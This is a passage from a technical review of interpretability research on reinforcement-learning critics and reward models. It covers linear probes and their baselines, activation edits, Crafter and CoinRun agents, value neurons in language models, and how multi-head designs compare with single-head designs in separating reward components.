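Here $h_\ell(s)$ is the list of numbers in layer ℓ, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the fitted weights and constant. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in component values that the probe predicts. It should be measured on episodes not used for fitting, because neighbouring steps of one episode are almost the same.

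A high score can have uninteresting explanations. If the agent's input includes the battery level, for example, a probe may read the energy value straight from the input. The experimenter should therefore fit the same probe to the raw observation. Probing an untrained network with the same architecture is also useful, because even random layers can rearrange the input in ways that help a linear probe.

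*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such baselines matter. The paper studies robot policies that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers train these policies to imitate demonstrations, not to estimate success. A linear probe on one of them, Pi0.5, still predicted a discounted measure of eventual success with an R² of 0.74 on new attempts at familiar tasks. But a random projection, which has no learned weights, reached 0.56, and a general-purpose image network reached 0.69, so most of the score was available without any training on robots.

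A probe might also score well by detecting which task the robot was doing or how much time had passed. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of states from the same task and time step. The probe ranked the more promising state higher about 92% of the time, and its accuracy fell to chance when they randomly swapped which state in each pair counted as better.

For reward components, the main shortcut to rule out is the total. When two components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a layer that holds only their sum still lets a probe predict each of them with an R² of 0.5. The experimenter can subtract the part of each component that the total predicts, and probe for what remains:

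$$\tilde V_c = V_c - \beta_c V, \qquad \beta_c = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(V_c, V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)}$$

In this example, β is one half, so the remainder for damage is half the difference between the damage value and the parcel value. The delivery robot's loading bay and corridor both have a total of 5, but their remainders are −5.5 and −2.5. A linear probe cannot recover these two different remainders from a layer that holds only the total.

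### Changing what the probe finds

A successful probe identifies a direction in the layer's activity, and the experimenter can then push the activity along it:

$$h' = h + \frac{\Delta}{\lVert w_c \rVert^2}\, w_c$$

This changes the probe's reading by exactly Δ. Suppose the experimenter lowers the damage reading by 3 in the robot's last layer. If the layer holds the parcel and damage values as two separate numbers, the critic's total falls by 3 and the parcel reading stays the same. If the layer holds only the total, the best damage probe reads half of it, so lowering that reading by 3 lowers the total by 6 and the parcel reading by 3. The size of the effect and any side effects are therefore as informative as whether there is an effect.

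Edits to earlier layers are stronger evidence than edits to the last one. The value head only adds up the last layer's numbers, so its response depends only on how much the edit changes that sum. After an earlier edit, the remaining layers must still process the altered damage value as they would a real one. The experimenter should also test edits of the same size in random directions and keep the activity within its normal range, since a network may react strongly to activity it has never produced before.

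| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The probe predicts no more than the total does | The layer has merged the components, or stores them in a form that a linear probe cannot read |
| The probe beats the total, but not the raw observation or the untrained network | The information is present, but there is no sign that training put it there |
| The probe beats every baseline, but the edit has no effect | The layer carries the component, but the critic does not use it in that form |
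| The edit changes the total by the wrong amount, or also changes other components | The probe has found something the components share, such as the number of obstacles |
| The edit changes the total as predicted and leaves the other components alone | The critic keeps the component separate and uses it |

The edit's effect on behaviour depends on the robot's architecture. If the actor and critic share a trunk, making damage look worse should lead the robot to favour the corridor. If they are separate networks, as they often are in PPO, editing the critic of a trained agent cannot affect its behaviour, because the agent uses the critic only during training. The experimenter would have to probe and edit the actor too.

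A useful control would be a multi-head critic with the same trunk design, trained on the same recorded experience but with one head per component. If its heads are linear, its last layer has to encode its component estimates, so a probe should find them there. If the probe succeeds on the multi-head critic and fails on the single-head critic, the likely cause is training on a single total. If it fails on both, the cause is more likely to be the probe, the data or the multi-head critic's own estimates.

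No published comparison of this kind appears to exist either. The closest finding is about rewards split by time. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), Towers, Du and colleagues built Q-networks with a separate output for each of the next several rewards and one more for all later rewards.

When Towers and colleagues trained the network only on the error in the sum of its outputs, the outputs did not converge to the correct separate values, so they had to give each output its own target. This finding concerns only the outputs, so the hidden layers could still have held the separate values in another form.

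### Editing the states a critic evaluates

Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, has a reward with two different components. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe. It also gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers and is penalized 0.1 for each point of health it loses. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a PPO agent with a single-head critic on the sum of the two. They froze the network after 10 billion steps and edited game states to see how the critic's estimate changed.

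An agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. For 3,483 states in which the agent was about to collect its first diamond, the researchers made four versions of each state, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. A critic that has learned the rule should give the highest value to the version with both, and this one did so in 95.6% of cases. Random ranking would give 25%. In a similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe, the critic ranked the expected version first in 87.7% of cases. It also valued a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, above an unripe one in 99.3% of cases.

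These results are more impressive because the critic usually lowers its estimate when the agent's inventory grows. Each achievement is rewarded only once, so an agent carrying many tools has fewer rewards left to collect. The researchers swapped the inventories of early and late states from the same episode. In 89.1% of 10,000 episodes, the late inventory led to a lower estimate in both states. In the diamond test, the benefit of being able to mine the diamond had to outweigh this effect.

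The critic's value estimate also depended on the agent's needs. Naderi and colleagues measured how much nearby water raised the estimate for agents with high or low health and high or low internal water. They expected the largest increase when both were low, and found it in 82.3% of cases. The result for food was 83.2%. In most of the failures, nearby water or food raised the estimate at least as much for an agent in full health as for one in low health.

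The most striking finding concerned the agent's behaviour. In 69.0% of the evaluation episodes, the agent died in lava. Naderi and colleagues explain this by the balance between the two kinds of reward. Late in an episode, the agent has completed most of the achievements it is able to complete, so that component offers little. The health component is then more likely to cost points than to earn them. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing a point of health now and recovering it 20 steps later is worth

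$$-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{20} \approx -0.018$$

An agent that starves from full health loses up to 0.9 points before discounting, whereas one that walks into lava ends the episode with no penalty. When there is almost no reward left to earn, walking into lava gives the higher composite return.

Several details fit this explanation. Lava deaths were more common in episodes where the agent had already collected a diamond (78.0%) than in the rest (64.2%). Just before the agent entered the lava, its food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, although it was in full health in 57.2%. The critic's estimate was negative in 71.8% of cases. When the researchers trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, it stopped killing itself and became much better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant. The improvement doesn't prove the explanation,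 because the penalty would also discourage careless deaths, and each agent came from a single training run.

The study measured only the critic's output, so its results don't show whether the critic estimates future achievements and health changes separately or estimates only their total. An accurate critic would pass all of these tests in either case.

The edits do not isolate the components either. Water helps an agent in poor health avoid health penalties, but it also keeps the agent alive to complete more achievements, so a rise in the critic's estimate could come from either component. Crafter would still suit a direct test well, because an experimenter can easily record the two kinds of reward separately and already has a set of edits that the critic responds to.

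### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

Researchers used PPO to train a transformer with about 5 million parameters for 1 billion steps on Craftax, a more complex game of the same kind. The agent earned rewards for a series of increasingly difficult achievements. The researchers then looked inside the agent to find out whether it represented its current goal and whether they could replace that goal with another.

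Researchers trained linear probes to predict several candidate goals from the agent's hidden activity. The probes were very accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation. The agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what it should do next, so a probe can predict the likely goal without using the network's activity. The researchers then added the directions found by the probes to the agent's hidden activity, but this did not make it pursue other goals.

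The comparison with the raw observation shows why the baseline is necessary, but it cannot show that the agent lacks goal representations. If a simple probe can already read a goal from the input, it will score about the same on a network that represents the goal as on one that only passes the input along. The failed edits are stronger evidence against goal representations, although they rule out only the directions the researchers tried.

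Changing the agent's weights worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent on other reward functions, such as one that gave reward only for killing cows, and transplanted some of the fine-tuned weights into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the fine-tuned copy on the new reward. The researchers concluded that the agent has separate sets of weights for particular goals and no general setting for its goal that they could redirect. They suspect that these weights produce immediate reactions to the surroundings rather than long-term planning.

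The experiment shows that a small change to the agent's weights can redirect it. But the transplanted weights came from extra training on a single reward, so this could be true even if the original agent's critic merges every achievement into one estimate. A more direct test of whether the agent stores its rewards separately would be to weaken some of its original weights and check whether it stops pursuing one achievement while still pursuing the others.

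### Objects and targets in the middle layers

Other game-playing agents have internal features that researchers can both read and change. *Understanding RL Vision* examined a PPO agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching a coin. The critic's estimate is therefore roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level. The paper used attribution, a method that estimates how much each part of a hidden layer raises or lowers an output. It found that the third of the five convolutional layers that process the image contained features for objects such as coins, enemies and spinning saws, and that these features raised or lowered the critic's estimate.

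To check this, the researchers changed the network's weights to blind the agent to saws. Saws then caused it to fail 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes barely changed. Making the saws invisible in the game raised the failure rate to 32.2%, so the weight change only partly blinded the agent, which must have had other ways to detect saws.

The CoinRun experiment shows that a network with one value output can build its estimate from distinct parts, and that removing one part can leave the others working. The objects in CoinRun are not reward components, however, because each matters only through its effect on the single reward. If hitting a saw carried its own penalty, this layer would contain much of the information the critic needed to calculate the penalty's expected return. The experiment does not show whether a later layer would represent that return as a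 separate quantity.

The researchers could find clear features only in agents that had trained on a wide variety of levels. With 100 training levels, two raters judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable, depending on the rater and the training run. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%. The raters could partly guess which agent they were judging. The researchers suggest that varied training leads to interpretable features, but they call this explanation highly unproven. If it is right, a failure to find reward components in an agent trained on a few fixed levels would be weak evidence about agents with more varied training.

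*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it appeared elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so a single reward appeared to have produced two goals. A statistical model based on three distances in the maze correctly predicted the agent's choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

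About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. A channel is a grid of numbers that covers the whole image. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. At the point where the routes diverged, the agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

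Setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value could send the agent to a different part of the maze, but the method worked poorly for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels was only slightly more effective than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese outside these channels. Researchers can thus read a goal inside a network and partly change it even when no single location holds all of it.

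*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a smaller network trained to collect blue, green and red keys, which open locks, and then a gem. The network used the same channels for all four targets, at different levels of activity, rather than separate channels for each. Adding one constant to every number in a layer switched the agent from collecting the blue key first 93% of the time to collecting the green key first 94% of the time. If reward components share channels in the same way, a researcher who looks for a dedicated damage channel will not find one, though a probe that combines many channels might still detect the damage component.

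Linear probes on each layer of this agent measured how well its activity revealed the current target and the direction to move in:

| Layer | Current target | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2 | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3 | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4 | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
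| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

A probe can easily read the target from the middle of the network, but does no better than chance in the final layer. This pattern would fit reward components surviving in the middle layers and merging near the output. However, a failed probe can mean that the probe missed the information. The probe on the whole first layer also performed at chance, although some individual channels there detected particular keys with more than 90% accuracy. In the last layer, the probe could not even read the direction, although the agent still had to choose where to go. The targets were also stages of one task, and the study did not measure the expected reward from each.

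Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied multiple goals through behaviour alone. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never been trained to seek, and recorded which it reached first.

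Each agent's choices fitted a single scale well. The researchers scored every object using some of the agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. After training on a second object, the agents also kept some of their preference for the first object's features. If the two objects shared a feature, such as shape, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second object's new feature less.

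As with the language models in *Utility Engineering*, a single scale that fits an agent's choices does not show how the agent makes them. The agent could value red and crosses separately and add the two values, or it could respond to each combination as a whole. Earlier preferences did persist, which shows that training on a new reward can leave traces of an old one. But the rewards in these experiments came one after another, whereas the components of a composite reward are present together throughout training.

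### What the critic keeps and what the actor keeps

All these agents both estimate value and choose actions, so it matters which of the two an internal feature is used for. Garcin and McInroe compared agents with separate actor and critic networks to PPO agents whose actor and critic share a trunk, across 16 video games. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reveals about another.

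When the actor and critic were separate networks, the critic's hidden activity contained 35% more information about which level the agent was playing than a shared trunk's did, while the actor's contained 20% less. The critic also had far more information about how one moment leads to the next, and the actor had more about the agent's actions.

Garcin and McInroe define the most compressed critic that, in theory, still makes perfect predictions, and it keeps only the value itself. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line. Its value depends on how many parts remain, so the most compressed critic would track only that number, and an actor that relied on this critic's representation could not tell a good part from a faulty one. Trained critics keep much more information than this, so they could still represent component values, although Garcin and McInroe did not measure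 them.

Separating the networks also increased the information about value in the actor by 37%, although the actor's own training did not require it. Garcin and McInroe traced the increase to the data: the critic influenced the policy so that the agent reached situations where the observations contained more information about value. The actor did not become significantly better at extracting that information. The same effect could explain a damage estimate that a probe finds in the actor, and probing the raw observations as a baseline would help to detect this.

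Even the total value can be hard to find in an actor. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues examined PPO agents that play Pong. Pong is zero-sum, so a direction that represents value should give opposite readings when the same moment is seen from each player's side. They first searched for such a direction without labels, and found the value estimate in the critic's late layers. In the actor, the same search found which side the ball was on and where it was heading, which also reverse when the players swap sides. They could find value in the actor only with probes trained on the critic's outputs.

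Dumas and colleagues describe this as an early exploration and did not measure the probes' accuracy. The obstacle they met would probably be worse for reward components. The total can be compared with a known output, but a search for two components without labels would also have to deal with the many different splits that add up to the same total.

### Estimates of success in language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often have no critic, but the model that writes the answers (the actor) can still contain information about value. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a method that uses a small model to estimate value from the actor's internal states. In a mathematical reasoning experiment, training with this method led to a higher score than PPO with a separate critic as large as the actor.

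Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the individual neurons that carry such information. They trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict from a model's hidden activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. They then removed the inputs that mattered least to the probe. It predicted about as well using only the remaining neurons, less than 1% of the total, which they call value neurons. The probe could make moderately accurate predictions before the model began its answer.

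The researchers also disabled these neurons in a model with 7 billion parameters that had solved 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Setting the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero reduced its accuracy to 20.3%, averaged across the four layers they tried. Disabling the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. In one of these layers, they also tested the effect on the model's recall of facts, which was small. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

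Xu and colleagues present these interventions as preliminary. The selected neurons may include some that just have very large activity, and a probe trained on different answers might select others. The results also don't fully support the neurons' name. If the neurons represent expected success, changing them should first change the model's estimate of its chance of success, and a collapse in mathematical ability does not demonstrate that. Solving a mathematics problem also takes many more steps than recalling a fact, so general damage to the network could harm mathematics much more than recall.

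The experiments used one reward, for a correct answer. Xu and colleagues argue that a few neurons can be enough to represent the chance of success because it is a single number. By the same argument, a model trained on correctness and length would need one number to represent the combined value and two to represent the components separately. Models trained on both rewards already exist, such as those of Liu and colleagues. Researchers could look in these models for separate groups of neurons that predict each reward, then check whether changing one group leaves the other prediction intact.

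When a language model does have a critic, the critic's accuracy limits what a probe is likely to find. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that PPO critics can tell different answers apart but fail to track how value changes within a single answer. Suppose a model makes an error halfway through a calculation and will lose the reward for correctness as a result. If the critic's estimate of total reward does not fall at that point, there is little reason to expect the critic to contain an accurate estimate of the correctness component. An experimenter should therefore check that the critic predicts the total reward before probing for its components.

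## Do separate heads produce separate processing inside the network?

When a multi-head critic has linear heads on a shared trunk, the trunk's last layer has to contain every component estimate, but the earlier layers don't have to keep the components separate. They could process parcels and damage along separate paths from the start, or mix the two until just before the output.

The actor usually learns from the sum of the component advantages, so its training signal is much the same whether the critic has one head or several.

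### How heads pull on shared layers

Heads shape the trunk through their errors. Suppose the trunk's last layer produces a list of numbers h, and head c computes its estimate as $v_c = w_c \cdot h$. If $y_c$ is that head's training target, squared-error training pushes h in these directions:

$$\text{one head: } (y - v)\,w \qquad\qquad \text{several heads: } \sum_c (y_c - v_c)\,w_c$$

With one head, training pushes the network's activity along the same line in every state, whereas with several heads, each reward component can push it in its own direction. If the delivery robot's critic estimates 11 for parcels and −6 for damage when the correct values are 8 and −3, the total is still correct at 5. Training on the total would therefore change nothing, while training each head on its own component would correct both estimates.

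Separate heads therefore give training a way to pull the components apart in the trunk, but they also let the components interfere with each other. Let $g_i$ be the direction in which component i would change the shared weights. Two components conflict when

$$g_i \cdot g_j < 0$$

The two directions are then more than 90 degrees apart, so a small step that helps one component sets the other back. SAC-D repairs such conflicts in its critic and GCR-PPO in its actor. To protect a high-priority direction $g_j$ from a conflicting low-priority direction $g_i$, Munn and colleagues use this projection:

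$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j$$

For example, the progress update to two of the actor's weights might be (2, 0), and the energy update might be (−1, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), which loses half of the progress update. The projection changes the energy update to (0, 1), so the sum becomes (2, 1).

This repair improved performance more on tasks with more conflict between reward components. Munn and colleagues counted the pairs of components whose gradients conflicted during training. Across the 13 standard tasks, this count had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the improvement over PPO (p = 0.004). The improvement was 1.1% on a quadcopter task that averaged 0.15 conflicting pairs, and 34.2% on a task that averaged 30.7 pairs, in which the humanoid robot Digit has to move and handle objects.

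The count tends to rise with the number of reward terms, which could explain part of this pattern. Conflict and improvement were not significantly correlated within either of the two harder custom tasks. Of the 13 standard tasks, only four individually improved significantly, and one got significantly worse.

Much of the benefit on the harder tasks came from the designer's priorities among the reward components. A version of the method that treated all components equally did about as well on the standard tasks, improving on PPO by 4.8% compared with 4.6% for the full method. But on the running task it improved on PPO by 30.5% instead of 79.7%, and on the throwing task it did 65% worse than PPO.

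On the running task, the conflicts weakened during training. The network may have learned to use different weights for different components, or the robot may have found a gait that satisfied several objectives at once. The gradients alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. For example, if running faster always takes more energy, the two components will conflict over the robot's movements even if the actor's earlier layers keep them completely separate.

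### One head or several

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares head designs more directly, in image generation. The researchers trained models that start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Only the finished image earns a reward, so they trained a critic to predict that reward from the noisy intermediate stages. The critic began as a copy of the image generator, with extra layers to output a value.

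They used three rewards with equal weights. CLIP measures how well an image matches its text prompt, HPSv2.1 estimates how much people would like it, and GenEval checks whether it has the composition the prompt asked for. They compared a critic that had one head for each reward with a critic that had a single head for all three:

| Reward | Before training | Single head | One head per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
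| CLIP | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.290 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.344 |
| GenEval | 0.156 | 0.424 | 0.499 |

Separate heads did better on all three rewards, with the largest gain, about 18%, on GenEval. Liang and colleagues suggest that separate heads reduce interference and better handle rewards on different scales. Scale alone might explain the result, since each head can learn its own range. The experiment measured image quality, so the shared layers could mix the rewards just as much in both critics.

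Two other 2026 studies tested how much of the network the heads should share, although their heads did not correspond to reward components. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) examined agents that train in several environments at once. A critic with one head per environment beat a critic with a single output, even when the single-output critic was about five times larger. But giving each environment its own value network, with no shared layers, made learning much slower.

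*Short-to-Long* (2026) reports evidence to the contrary. Its agents learned four values with different discount factors on 57 Atari games, and they scored higher with separate networks than with four heads on one trunk. Size could explain part of the difference, because the separate networks had four times as many weights in total. When the researchers widened the shared network to match, it still scored slightly lower, 1.03 compared with 1.06 on a scale where 1 is human performance.

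Whether a shared trunk helps may therefore depend on what the heads have to predict. The result for environments also has a cause that does not apply to reward components. The same observation can have a different value in each environment, so a critic that has no information about which environment it is in cannot output the correct value for each. A composite reward has one correct total for each state, so a single head can in principle predict it perfectly.

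### Reward models with several heads

Reward models have a wider range of head designs than critics, but they score finished answers and do not predict return. If a reward model has several heads, they estimate the reward components themselves, not the expected return from each one.

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a scoring head to a language model. They then train it on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other, by reducing

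$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, $y^{+}$ is the preferred answer and $y^{-}$ is the rejected one. The function σ turns the difference between their scores into a probability, so the loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs for scoring answers to questions about images. A language model had labelled each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness and chosen how much each quality should count for that question.

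- The single design had one head for the overall score.
- The sequential design first learned heads for helpfulness and harmlessness, then froze them and trained a small network to combine their outputs.
- The parallel design trained heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and the overall score together.

When the labels of two answers differed by at least 2 points, the overall score ranked the better answer first in 79.1% of pairs with the single design, 85.5% with the sequential design and 96.3% with the parallel design. Wen and colleagues attribute the sequential design's weakness to errors that pass from the early heads to the final score, but those heads were quite accurate, at 92.6% for helpfulness and 87.9% for harmlessness.

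The combining step may have been the larger problem, because its only input was the heads' scores, while the right weights depended on the question. An answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness should get 2 overall if only helpfulness counts, but 0.5 if both count equally. A network whose only input is those two scores has to produce the same overall score in both cases. The parallel design avoids this because its overall head takes its input from the trunk, which has processed the question.

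This also means the parallel model does not calculate its overall score from the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Those scores could be accurate while the overall head uses other information in the trunk. A developer who used them to explain the overall score would need to check that they agree with it.

The single-head design also learned from fewer labels, since its training data left out the separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Its lower accuracy could come from the missing labels rather than from having fewer heads.

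Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that the extra information is the main benefit. They trained one head for overall preference and several for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity on the same trunk. The overall head learned from preference pairs and the attribute heads from numerical ratings. The two datasets did not have to contain the same answers.

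Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, training the heads together gives both kinds of head a lower expected error than training them apart. The statistical idea is that both datasets provide information about the same trunk weights. If $I_S$ measures the information in the preference pairs and $I_M$ the information in the ratings, the remaining uncertainty about the weights θ is roughly

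$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta) \approx (I_S + I_M)^{-1}$$

More information reduces uncertainty and therefore error. Wen and colleagues extend this argument to their three designs. The argument relies on the assumption that one setting of the trunk's weights suits every head. A small network with conflicting objectives may have no such setting, in which case joint training could make some heads worse.

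In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training the attribute heads and the overall head together improved both. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the smaller of two training sets, the average of the attribute heads scored 79.9 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 66.0 when they were trained alone. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the overall head's score rose from 64.2 to 71.0. The first result is an average, so it does not show that every attribute head became more accurate.

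These gains come from heads sharing what they learn, so they give no reason to expect separate processing in the trunk. Zhang and colleagues prove that a high overall score puts a lower limit on the average attribute score, provided that people's preferences and the ratings broadly agree. Keeping the heads separate helps training less when they agree more strongly.

### Which parts get the credit

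In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined the internals of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Skywork has one output, while ArmoRM has 19 for different qualities of an answer and another network that weights them according to the prompt.

Both models have 32 layers, and each layer has two parts: an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the result. All 64 parts add their outputs to a running total, and the scoring head takes a weighted sum of the final total. Leaving aside a rescaling step at the end, the score therefore splits into one contribution per part:

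$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{p=1}^{64} w \cdot u_p + b$$

In this sum, $h_0$ is the total before the first layer, $u_p$ is what part p adds, w holds the head's weights and b is a constant. Attribution here credits each part with its term.

Nadaf ran both models on pairs of answers that tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity, and listed the ten parts of each model with the most credit for each quality. Any two lists shared nine or ten parts in Skywork, the single-output model, and six to eight in ArmoRM, the multi-output model. Dividing the number of parts on both lists by the number on either gives an overlap of 0.82 to 1.00 for Skywork and 0.43 to 0.67 for ArmoRM. Nadaf concludes that the single-output model uses the same parts for every quality, while the multi-output model uses different ones.

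Even ArmoRM's lists overlap a good deal, since two random lists of ten would share fewer than two parts on average. The two models also differ in their training data and in the language models they started from. ArmoRM's developers fitted its 19 outputs to the frozen trunk of an existing single-output reward model, so those outputs can only have changed which of the trunk's activity counts towards the score, not how the trunk processes an answer.

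ArmoRM has no single scoring direction, so Nadaf's software uses the average of the model's 19 directions by default. Credit along that average is not the same as credit for the safety or helpfulness output.

A more serious problem is that credit did not predict causal effect. Nadaf took one pair of answers each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, swapped the activity of one part at a time between the preferred and the rejected answer, and measured how much the score changed. The average rank correlation between credit and effect was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM, and none of the six individual correlations was above 0.13. If attribution identified the parts that matter, parts with more credit should have had larger effects.

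In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs received the most credit but had almost no effect when swapped, while the first two had the largest effects. Nadaf's explanation is that other paths compensate for a change to a late component, while everything after the early ones depends on them. This cannot fully explain the result for the last MLP, because no later layer can compensate for a change to it. The last MLP might add a similar amount to both answers' scores, in which case it would get a lot of credit but swapping its activity would change little.

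If so, Skywork's nearly identical lists may only show that its last few layers contribute heavily to every score. The last MLP was among the top ten parts in at least 198 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. Nadaf also compared the directions in each model's activity that correspond to the four qualities. The similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM, where 1 means the same direction. The two models differ much less clearly on this measure than in their lists.

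### Three reward models from one starting point

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, avoided many of these problems by comparing reward models trained from the same language model. They used a public dataset of human preferences with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. From each of six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, they trained a helpful-only, a harmless-only and a mixed reward model. They did this three times, producing 54 reward models, each with a single output.

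The mixed models did not learn from an explicit sum of two rewards. Each training pair reflected a judgement about one of the goals, and the model had to fit both kinds of pair with one score. The goals often pulled in opposite directions, as two sets of test questions show:

| Reward model | Correct on requests it should refuse | Correct on safe requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless-only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
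| Mixed | 86.1% | 63.9% |
| Helpful-only | 11.5% | 91.4% |

On new pairs of the kind each model had trained on, the mixed models averaged 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for the helpful-only models and 72% for the harmless-only ones. Model size may matter. In one of the two language model families, the mixed model's deficit shrank from about 6 percentage points at the smallest size to about 1 at the largest, but the other family showed no such trend.

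Tanwar and Atanasova see stronger signs of interference in another measure. The mixed model answered correctly only 62% of the harmlessness test items, and 57% of the helpfulness test items, that at least one specialised model got right. This standard is very demanding, because a model that nearly always favours refusing and one that nearly always favours answering will between them get almost every item right, and no single model could be expected to match that.

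The researchers then looked for the neurons (individual numbers in a hidden layer) that mattered for each goal. They ranked them by average activity on the relevant data and kept the top 10%. The overlap between the helpful-only and harmless-only models, again measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, was about 50%. The mixed model overlapped 60% with the helpful-only model and 50% with the harmless-only model.

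Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. Random sets not matched by layer would overlap by only about 5%, because the selected neurons are concentrated in the late layers. The observed overlaps are clearly above both figures. But a neuron that was very active in the original language model will probably stay active in all three reward models whatever they learn, so the overlap may partly reflect their common origin. Comparing the sets with the most active neurons in the original model would help to rule this out.

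### What happened when researchers switched neurons off

Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the neurons mattered by setting the neurons' activity to zero. In the harmless-only models, this lowered average accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In the helpful-only models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. They conclude that these neurons support one goal and suppress the other.

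The individual results also fit a simpler explanation, that damage could have made the models' scores less decisive without any neuron suppressing the opposite goal. Guessing would be right half the time on the two sets of questions in the table above, and every accuracy figure for the specialised models moved towards 50%. For the harmless-only models, 98.7% fell to 71.2% and 5.8% rose to 32.8%. For the helpful-only models, 91.4% fell to 70.1% and 11.5% rose to 27.5%. The researchers also found that the models' scores became more concentrated around zero.

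They then switched off three groups of neurons in the mixed models: those shared by both specialised models, those found only in the harmless-only model, and those found only in the helpful-only model.

| Neurons switched off in the mixed model | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Common to both specialised models | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmless-only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
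| Helpful-only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

Switching off the harmless-only neurons lowered accuracy on all six tests that mostly call for refusal, by between 1.7 and 5.9 points, and raised it on both tests that call for an answer, by 9.7 and 6.2 points. Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise how much the common neurons matter, but these opposite effects, which can't be seen in the averages, are the most interesting result for the question of separate components.

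A drift towards guessing cannot explain this, because the mixed models already scored above 50% on both of those tests and moved further from 50%. They favoured answering more, as expected if they had lost part of what they had learned about harmlessness. Switching off the helpful-only neurons mostly had the opposite effect, but no change was larger than 2 points. A network with one output therefore seems to have kept its two goals partly in separate neurons. The effects are small, and because the figures are averages over several models, the separation may be stronger in some models than in others.

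In a final experiment, the researchers copied neuron activity from each specialised model into the mixed model. They scored a result +1 if the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average score was −0.50 for the common neurons and +0.38 for random neurons. They take this as evidence that the two goals compete for the same neurons.

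On helpfulness tests, however, the average for the common neurons was close to zero (−0.04). The measure also appears noisy, since a second set of random neurons averaged 0.00 on the harmlessness tests, compared with +0.38 for the first set. Because the copied activity came from the specialised models, the experiment shows that the two kinds of training changed the same neurons in ways that push a score in opposite directions, but not that the mixed model holds both signals in those neurons at once.

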